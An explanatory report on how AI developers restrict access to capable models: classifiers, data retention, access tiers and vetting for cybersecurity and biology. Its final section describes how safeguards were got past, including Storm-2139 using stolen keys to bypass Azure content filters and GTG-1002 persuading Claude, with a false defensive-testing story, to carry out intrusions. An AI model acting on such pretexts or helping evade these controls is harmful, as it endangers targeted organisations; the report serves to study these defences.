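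Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It again has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most applications, requests to Fable 5.2 that are flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Mythos 5.2, the unrestricted version, remains limited to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

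Scores on a test of scientific work with computers suggest that the safeguards now reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. A safeguard can still make an individual task fail completely. In one set of computer-use exercises, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. A company that gives an AI agent a long job may likewise end up with nothing usable if the job is stopped near the end.

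### Thirty days of stored requests

Searching for patterns across accounts requires a record of what people asked. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required all requests to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days, including those made through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

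The rule affected organisations with a zero data retention agreement, which many banks, hospitals and law firms need because they hold other people's confidential information. Even before the rule, these agreements let Anthropic keep the classifiers' results to enforce its policy, and store the requests themselves where the law required it or where it needed them to fight misuse. The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

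Customers objected to having their data kept for safety monitoring. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will keep their documents, and a bank may have to notify every customer before it adds a supplier that stores their data. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the business consultancy Forrester, also raised the possibility that a government might see the stored records. This risk exists with any stored data, and a company can avoid it by not keeping the data.

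Anthropic gave way in September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, but sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Willing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose the month before, designed to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' requests and answers.

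The new arrangement should work well when a criminal steals an employee's password, because the employer wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection when the company's own managers are the wrongdoers, because they would receive the warning. Anthropic presumably accepts this risk because these customers are mostly large, regulated businesses with a great deal to lose.

The system was due to reach customers in stages from the autumn. Fable 5.2 still comes with 30-day storage by default, but eligible customers may use it with zero data retention until the new system is ready for them. In the meantime, Anthropic can do less to connect suspicious requests that are spread over several weeks or accounts.

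### Grok's paywall

A developer can also restrict a feature to people who pay. Charging discourages casual misuse, and a payment card makes an account easier to trace. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took this approach in January 2026 after a scandal over its model Grok.

On the social network X, users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. From late December, many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the resulting pictures appeared to show children. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January, Grok began answering requests for pictures on X with a message that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images.

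The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims and said it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Journalists found that people could still make such images for free in Grok's separate app and on its website. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. X also kept the paywall, arguing that this would help hold abusers to account.

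The critics were right that charging for a subscription does not screen out people who intend harm. A man who wants to humiliate a colleague can afford a few dollars a month, and his card details help the police only if she finds the picture, reports it and persuades them to ask X for his name. The company also earns money from him. A paywall shuts out people who were using the free tool to make harmless pictures, whereas the later ban targeted the harmful act itself. Because the two measures came only five days apart, a fall in the number of such pictures would not show how much the charge had contributed.

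### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

X could impose a new rule on its users overnight, but when Anthropic tried to hold the US Defense Department to two existing rules, the department had ways to retaliate.

In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it pressed its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic was willing to support most military and intelligence work but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

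Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both restrictions in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He was also concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anybody's life.

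The department answered that the law already forbids unlawful surveillance, that it had its own rules on autonomous weapons, and that it did not want to break either. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to make such decisions. But, as Amodei argued about purchased data, a promise to obey the law offers no protection where the law permits what he feared.

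On 27 February the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) directly links the designation to the company's refusal to remove the two restrictions. Congress had intended the power to guard against sabotage by an adversary. Its use against Anthropic threatened the company's business with defence contractors as well as with the department, a far heavier penalty than losing one contract.

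OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law. It also planned to keep the model in the cloud, run its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI relied more on technical control and less on the right to refuse uses. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works because the operations are secret.

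Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

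That reasoning also applies to other developers. A developer that can update, restrict or withdraw a model can stop a hacker from using it, but military users may fear that the developer will change, restrict or withdraw it in the middle of an operation. An army that downloads an open-weight model does not have that worry, but no developer can enforce rules on how the army uses it. Anthropic's policy now allows the company to tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, but does not require it to do so.

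On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

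## How developers vet users and assign access tiers

When the freelance programmer asked Claude Fable 5 for an exploit, the classifier blocked her request because it could not verify that the dental clinic had agreed to the test. She could have written that it had, but an attacker could make the same claim. Developers therefore also check who is asking, and users who pass may get fewer blocks, a more capable model or both.

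### The same words from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may own the code and want to repair it, or may have stolen a copy and want to break into the systems of the company that runs it. A correct answer would help either user equally, and no classifier can tell from the wording which one is asking.

A cautious developer blocks both attackers and defenders, which makes the defenders' work harder. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

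Vetting gives developers information about a user that the user's request doesn't contain. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI's know-your-customer (KYC) check for individuals includes a government ID, examined by the verification company Persona, and signals such as the health of the person's device. OpenAI can then ban the person under their real name and perhaps pass that name to the police. A user who works in a security team or has published research is more likely to have an honest purpose.

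None of these checks can show what a user intends to do. A certified tester with a grudge against a former employer could pass them all, much as a money launderer with a genuine passport can open a bank account. AI developers therefore keep monitoring users after vetting them, as banks do with account holders.

### Anthropic's three tiers

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three tiers of access. Users don't need the programme for ordinary work such as reviewing code or patching a known flaw, which the public models already do.

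| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration tests with permission, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems with permission, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
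| Typical user | A hospital's security staff, a bug bounty hunter | A penetration-testing firm | A team that tests power grids or flight systems |
| Approved users | No default limit for an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A team's tier depends more on the work it does than on its employer's importance. A power company whose staff watch for intruders belongs in Defense Access, and only a red team that attacks the grid's control systems would need Specialized Access.

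Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models, with cybersecurity safeguards that vary by tier. A verified bug bounty hunter with a personal subscription can therefore use a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations had in April, but the safeguards should still block her requests to build attack tools.

Anthropic forbids some activities in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference, attacks that flood a service with traffic, mass destruction of data or devices, and physical damage. It also bans any request that states a malicious purpose, though most competent criminals will not disclose theirs. The ordinary usage policy still applies, and approval does not loosen the safeguards in other subjects, such as biology.

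### An application, step by step

If a six-person penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access, one of its account administrators applies for the whole firm through Anthropic's Verification Portal. The administrator describes the firm's work and provides information about themselves and the firm, including its legal name, address and business registration number. An individual applying for Defense Access would instead show a physical photo ID and perhaps take a live selfie.

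The firm then has to show that it really does this work. One strong proof in its own name is enough to support the application, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A small firm without such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
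- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

An in-house red team must instead document the company's security programme, name its leader, confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers links to public registries and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

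These requirements make deception slower and more expensive. A fraudster can register a company in an afternoon, but then has to wait a year, recruit or invent two certified testers and produce a believable client. Most petty criminals would give up, but the one-year wait applies equally to honest new firms.

The firm must also declare that it protects its own accounts. Red Team Access requires company accounts and devices, background checks on staff, limits on outgoing network connections, and phishing-resistant logins, which a fake login page cannot capture, such as physical security keys. Firms must also replace their API keys, the long passwords that software uses to reach a model, at least every seven days, because anyone who copies a key can use it from anywhere. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and protection against malware on centrally managed devices. Defense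 Access requires less, but from 15 December it will also require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys.

An attacker who cannot pass the vetting may find it easier to steal an account from someone who has. Even restricting Mythos Preview to a small group did not prevent unauthorised use. Anthropic relies on the firm's own statements for most of the security controls, but its software checks some of them directly. For instance, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

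While the firm waits for a decision, it has access to any lower tier it already qualifies for. If Anthropic refuses, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several grounds for refusal besides failure to prove identity. Anthropic considers whether somebody might divert the model to another use, and whether an outside power could compel the organisation to hand over access. An applicant can do little about the second risk if it comes from the country it operates in. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms whose main customers are armies, intelligence services or police forces. For Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation together with the US government.

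### After approval

Once the firm is approved, an administrator must assign the tier to individual employees before they have access. In the upper two tiers, those employees must belong to the team named in the application. In the console, every administrator uses a seat, and if a company exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A bank with 80 penetration testers would have to leave at least five of them out of Red Team Access.

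Anthropic stores enrolled users' requests by default, and it may still block some permitted work by mistake. It may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act within minutes against a stolen account, but an innocent firm that loses access in the middle of a client's test has little recourse.

The default approval also covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work. An organisation needs a second approval for each service it provides to clients. The freelance programmer can get Defense Access for her own code, but a penetration test of the clinic's website is client work that falls under Red Team Access, which excludes individuals. If she set up a company, she would probably need a second certified tester. The clinic would do better to hire an approved firm.

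### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

The programme grew out of an arrangement that had no general application process. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders a head start before other developers produced similar models. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

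Choosing partners by hand is a reasonable way to start. Anthropic could give the model to the people who maintain a widely used browser or operating system, and each fix they made would protect everyone who uses that software. But the method doesn't scale, and it favours organisations that Anthropic already knows.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They covered industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most were organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge the selection. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers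 and maintainers to need such tools eventually.

Anthropic ran the first Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing. This free scheme loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for approved applicants. The program had only one level of access, so Anthropic could not easily give a malware analyst more freedom without giving the same freedom to everyone else it had approved.

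The two schemes merged on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced the three tiers and opened Mythos 5.1 to people who qualified for any tier. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December, it had cut the target for Defense Access to two days, but Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

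### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and a smaller invitation-only programme offered more permissive models.

In April OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less and to examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, that a company can gradually automate. OpenAI did not think it practical or right "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with the release of Mythos Preview, which was then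 available to roughly 40 organisations.

The difference was smaller than it sounded, because the most permissive model still went first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia among the early participants. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were on both companies' lists. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain, who could check its abilities and safeguards.

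By May there were three access levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each allowed. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to fewer people, built a tool to carry out that attack.

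The last step, running the exploit on a live website, carries the most risk because an exploit on a practice server harms nobody. Even at the highest access level, the model could not verify that the user owned the website, so OpenAI relied on stronger vetting, limits on approved use and monitoring.

OpenAI later made the scheme part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and in August it reorganised access into two tiers, Blue and Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes one of the few measurements of what a tier unlocks. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required Red access, completed 95.0 per cent.

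Blue access removed the outer filters, but this made almost no difference on this test because the model had also learned to refuse such requests. The test did not cover everyday defensive work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with that. The results also show how much OpenAI entrusts to people with Red access. In one example, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a program that gets past a Mac's password store and reads the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief who copies those files can often enter somebody's accounts without a password.

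As of late November, individuals could apply only for Blue. They have to be at least 18, pay for a subscription and own a physical security key, and the scheme isn't available in every region. Red is for organisations, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which could prevent some accidents where an honest tester's AI agent accesses the wrong system, but is less help against somebody who lies about the scope.

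OpenAI now also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a matter of judgement, unlike the automatic criteria it favoured in April. Anthropic and OpenAI have ended up with similar systems. Anthropic started with chosen organisations and later admitted individuals, while OpenAI started with verified individuals and added upper tiers that those individuals can't enter.

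Cost can also keep defenders out. A rural water company may pass every check but be unable to afford the model or the staff to use it. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services.

### Biologists and voice actors

Biologists who need fewer blocks on their requests go through separate programmes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme for life-science research. The company considered an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended use. OpenAI lifted its blocks on dual-use biology for approved customers but still blocked requests that amounted to making a weapon. Anthropic allowed exemptions for vetted customers when it introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons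 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Vetting institutions makes sense in biology because a university laboratory has a safety committee, locked freezers and colleagues who might notice strange orders. A software researcher may have no such safeguards, which leaves only their reputation to vet. A wrong approval may also do more harm in biology, because nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread, while engineers can patch a hacked server.

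Microsoft has limited its custom voice service to approved customers since 2021, and it approves uses as well as customers. For example, a publisher with permission to build a synthetic narrator for its audiobooks would have to ask again before using the same voice for sales calls.

The publisher also needs the voice actor's written permission and a recording of the actor reading a statement of consent. Microsoft compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the training recordings. The fraudster from the earlier example, who has a few seconds of the grandson talking in an online video, would have no recording of the grandson giving consent. He could try to fake one with another voice model, but if he already had such a model, he would have little need for Microsoft's.

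This check works unusually well because a single recording provides evidence of both identity and consent. In cybersecurity, a developer can sometimes verify that an applicant controls a system, but can rarely verify that someone else has given the applicant permission to test theirs. Anthropic asks applicants who use a cloud service to run a command proving that they administer the account, but no comparable test shows that a dental clinic has agreed to let a freelancer attack its website. Approving each use separately is also slow. That is workable for a publisher that wants one narrator for years, but not for a security team that may begin a different task every hour.

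### Access to results only

A customer can benefit from a powerful model without using it directly. Anthropic argues that a model is most dangerous when users can steer it with their own instructions, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert. In August 2026, it began making Mythos 5's capabilities more widely available on this basis (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

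For example, in its own scanning tool, Claude Security, a business customer selects some of its code and Mythos 5 searches it in the background. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a type, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. The tool has no text box where the customer could ask the model for an exploit. Programmers who want help applying a fix use the models their company already had access to, and a person has to approve every patch.

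Outside companies can offer similar services if they get separate approval. In a managed service, the company's staff operate the model and review everything before it reaches the customer. The dental clinic could hire such a firm to test the login page and deliver a report and corrected code. In a constrained product, customers use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepted only expressions of interest in such products in October but was taking applications by December. It still does not accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

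OpenAI has a comparable partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner, which agrees the limits of each job with its customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. By contrast, users with ordinary Daybreak approval may not use the model to serve customers.

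This is probably the best arrangement available for the clinic. The clinic does not need a security team, and the firm it hires can check a signed contract and telephone the owner, which a classifier cannot do. The AI developer reaches all of the firm's clients by vetting only the firm, but it depends on the firm to turn away a client who asks for a test of somebody else's website.

Scan results can still be dual use. An attacker can use a list of flaws to decide where to attack, and can even find a flaw from its patch by comparing the old code with the new. A criminal with a stolen copy of a company's software could learn a great deal by submitting it for a scan, but would still have to write the exploit without the model's help. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on whether customers own the code they submit.

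Researchers lose more than clinics do when a product only returns patches. To investigate a new kind of flaw, they have to try unusual ideas and ask follow-up questions, which such a product doesn't let them do.

### Screening 100,000 applicants

Vetting can mistakenly admit malicious applicants or reject legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Fairly good vetting might reject 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and only 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would then admit 10 malicious applicants and reject 4,995 legitimate ones.

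| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 94,905 | 4,995 | 99,900 |
| Total | 94,915 | 5,085 | 100,000 |

The share of malicious people falls from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,500 users. But because nearly all applicants are legitimate, even a small error rate produces many wrong refusals, and the developer refuses about 55 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops. More than 98 per cent of the people refused are legitimate, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent.

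Stricter rules would stop a few more malicious applicants but turn away many more legitimate ones. Suppose the developer demanded more evidence and so rejected 99 per cent of malicious applicants and 20 per cent of legitimate ones. It would admit 1 malicious user instead of 10 and refuse 19,980 legitimate people. For each additional malicious applicant it stopped, it would refuse 1,665 more legitimate ones.

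Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with the access. If the tier allows only malware analysis, ten bad users among 95,000 may be tolerable, especially if monitoring catches some of them. If it allows attacks on the controls of a power grid, even one may be too many. This is a good argument for tiers, because a developer can use quick checks where mistakes would do little harm and slow, demanding ones where they would do more. A bug bounty hunter then doesn't have to meet the standard for somebody who tests aircraft systems.

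Allowing refused applicants to reapply helps honest applicants far more than malicious ones. If everyone refused in the first example applied again and faced the same odds, 9 more malicious applicants would get in, bringing the total to 19, while the number of legitimate applicants still refused would fall from 4,995 to about 250. In practice the odds would differ the second time, because a developer can compare the two applications and an honest firm can supply the missing certificate.

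The example treats all malicious applicants alike, which makes vetting look more effective than it is. The 90 that vetting stops are likely to be the clumsy ones, who use borrowed IDs and invented employers. The 10 it admits may include the patient, well-funded groups that could do the most damage, so stopping 90 per cent of the attackers does not necessarily prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

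Restricted access has helped defenders find many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reports that about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity during the project's first month or so. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

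Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By the time of the update, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but judged only 1,094 to be high or critical, so the model often rated flaws as more severe than they were.

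Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched only 75 of them, or about 14 per cent. Many reports were still recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted, but maintainers were also overwhelmed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

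Claude Security, running on the publicly available Opus 4.7, also helped companies patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. OpenAI says its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by April. The number of repairs seems to depend at least as much on who is responsible for the code as on who may use the strongest model.

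These figures show that capable models find flaws, which would also be true if the models were public, so they don't measure the effect of vetting. Measuring that would require an estimate of how many attacks the same model would have enabled without vetting. Mozilla's result comes closest to showing what defenders gained from early access, but it compares different browser versions as well as different models.

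The Anthropic and OpenAI programme guides also do not give error rates for vetting, namely the share of honest applicants refused and the share of malicious applicants admitted. Wrongful admissions are hard to estimate because an undetected attacker looks like a legitimate customer. Wrongful refusals are easier to estimate. A developer could have a second team review a random sample of refusals, or count how many refused applicants succeed when they reapply with better evidence.

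OpenAI has disclosed one technical fault in its verification process for individuals. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should not have passed. Ordinary applicants have little recourse when the process goes wrong, because OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

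## How excluded users get access anyway

When a developer approves a penetration-testing firm, it assumes that the firm's staff are the people using the account, that they told the truth about their purpose, that everyone else who can reach the model protects that access, and that the model's answers stay with the firm. Excluded users have exploited each of these assumptions without stealing the model's weights.

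### Stolen keys

A hosted model's server treats anyone who presents a valid API key as the customer. A programmer can expose a key by accident, such as by publishing code that still contains it. A thief who finds the key gets the customer's access and clean record, and the customer may be charged for the thief's use.

According to the security news site teiss, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were using other people's accounts to access its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models for businesses. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network called Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. They then bypassed the service's safeguards and resold the access to people who wanted forbidden content, such as sexual images of celebrities.

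That December, Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of breaking into its computers (Paganini, 2025, *Microsoft took legal action against crooks who developed a tool*). A developer could hardly make that accusation against someone who misuses their own copy of an open-weight model. The court let Microsoft seize a website connected to the network, and some members responded by blaming one another, according to The Record. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

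The lawsuit disrupted the business, but Microsoft filed it five months after discovering the abuse, and a US judgment may have little effect on a defendant in Iran. Revoking the stolen credentials was simpler, but it worked only for thefts Microsoft had noticed.

Short-lived keys limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. Under the seven-day limit in Anthropic's Red Team Access, a thief who gets a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with months or years for a key that never expires. The thief could make a few hundred pictures in that time, but a criminal who sells subscriptions would have to keep finding new keys.

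Honest firms have to automate the replacement, and if the automation fails on a Saturday, their product may stop working until Monday. A bank has engineers on call to fix it, while a freelance programmer has to build the system and deal with failures herself.

### Resold accounts

A reseller opens accounts, often under false names, and sells requests to people who cannot or do not want to open their own. The developer may check the reseller's identity, payment card and location, but it learns nothing about the buyers.

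On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of that software was originally made for red teams.

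The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Resold access therefore seems mainly to have made attacks faster and cheaper. The agency did not specify how many attackers used resellers, whom developers can cut off, and how many used open models.

Seat limits do little to prevent resale. A firm with 75 seats cannot openly add a 76th employee, but one employee could pass on requests from a hundred strangers, and the developer would still count one user. The developer is more likely to detect resale by checking stored requests. For example, if a penetration tester's account is active 24 hours a day in six languages, several people are probably using it.

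Many honest companies that build products on an API send strangers' requests through one account, as resellers do. To tell them from resellers, the model's developer has to ask what the product does and who uses it. A start-up may then have to explain an unfinished product to a supplier that could become a competitor.

### False claims of defensive work

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic reported that its operators had told Claude they worked for a security company and were carrying out defensive tests. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say that China-linked groups using Claude that year targeted foreign governments and critical infrastructure.

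Claude then did much of the work itself. According to the summary of Anthropic's report in Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents looked for weak points, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and analysed what they found. Anthropic counted about 30 targets and a few successful intrusions. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, it invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret. Such errors are likely to hinder attackers less with the far more capable models of late 2026.

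The lie worked because Claude had little information beyond what the operators told it. Fable 5.2's classifiers now redirect requests for exploits from ordinary users, whatever purpose they state. A similar group would have to tell the same lie in an application for vetted access and support it with a front company.

After noticing suspicious activity, Anthropic used its records to trace the operation over about ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), would have been less useful here because it sends its warnings to the customer, and the spies were the customer.

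A developer could also ask security firms to prove that each client had agreed to a test. Checking every job would be slow, and many testers promise not to reveal their clients' names. Random checks would take less work. If the developer checked one job in ten, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of checking at least one attack by a front company that attacked 30 organisations. An honest firm with 30 clients would face about three checks. The developer would have to contact clients directly, because a front company could forge a letter of consent. Even then, the check might come after the break-in.

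### Mythos Preview and a vendor's contractors

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview by hand, but other people could reach the model through companies that helped Anthropic develop it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had viewed.

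According to extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group combined this access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to reach Mythos. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to try new models and had not given Mythos any cybersecurity tasks. It built simple websites instead, partly to avoid detection. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

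Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no sign that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that such vendors help to develop models, so they were separate from the companies given Mythos to protect their software. Meanwhile, CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, did not yet have the model, according to Tech Brew (2026).

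Nobody has reported an attack by the group, which is reassuring. But most of the evidence about how the group used the model comes from one person, who has an obvious reason to make that use sound harmless.

Anthropic later published more about what is very probably the same incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises its account. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and used models outside their assigned work. The flaw remained open for several weeks and exposed Mythos Preview for roughly two of them, which matches the time between 7 April and Bloomberg's report. The model was running without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests about biology.

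Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the information came from an outsider. The company also admitted that an earlier risk report had overlooked the platforms where contractors evaluate its models, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Monitoring for dangerous requests was unlikely to catch people who were building simple websites. A permissions check that limited each contractor's key to their assigned models would have been more useful, because an evaluator of an older model could not have used their key to reach Mythos. This check would not inconvenience ordinary customers, though evaluators might have to wait for approval whenever their work changed.

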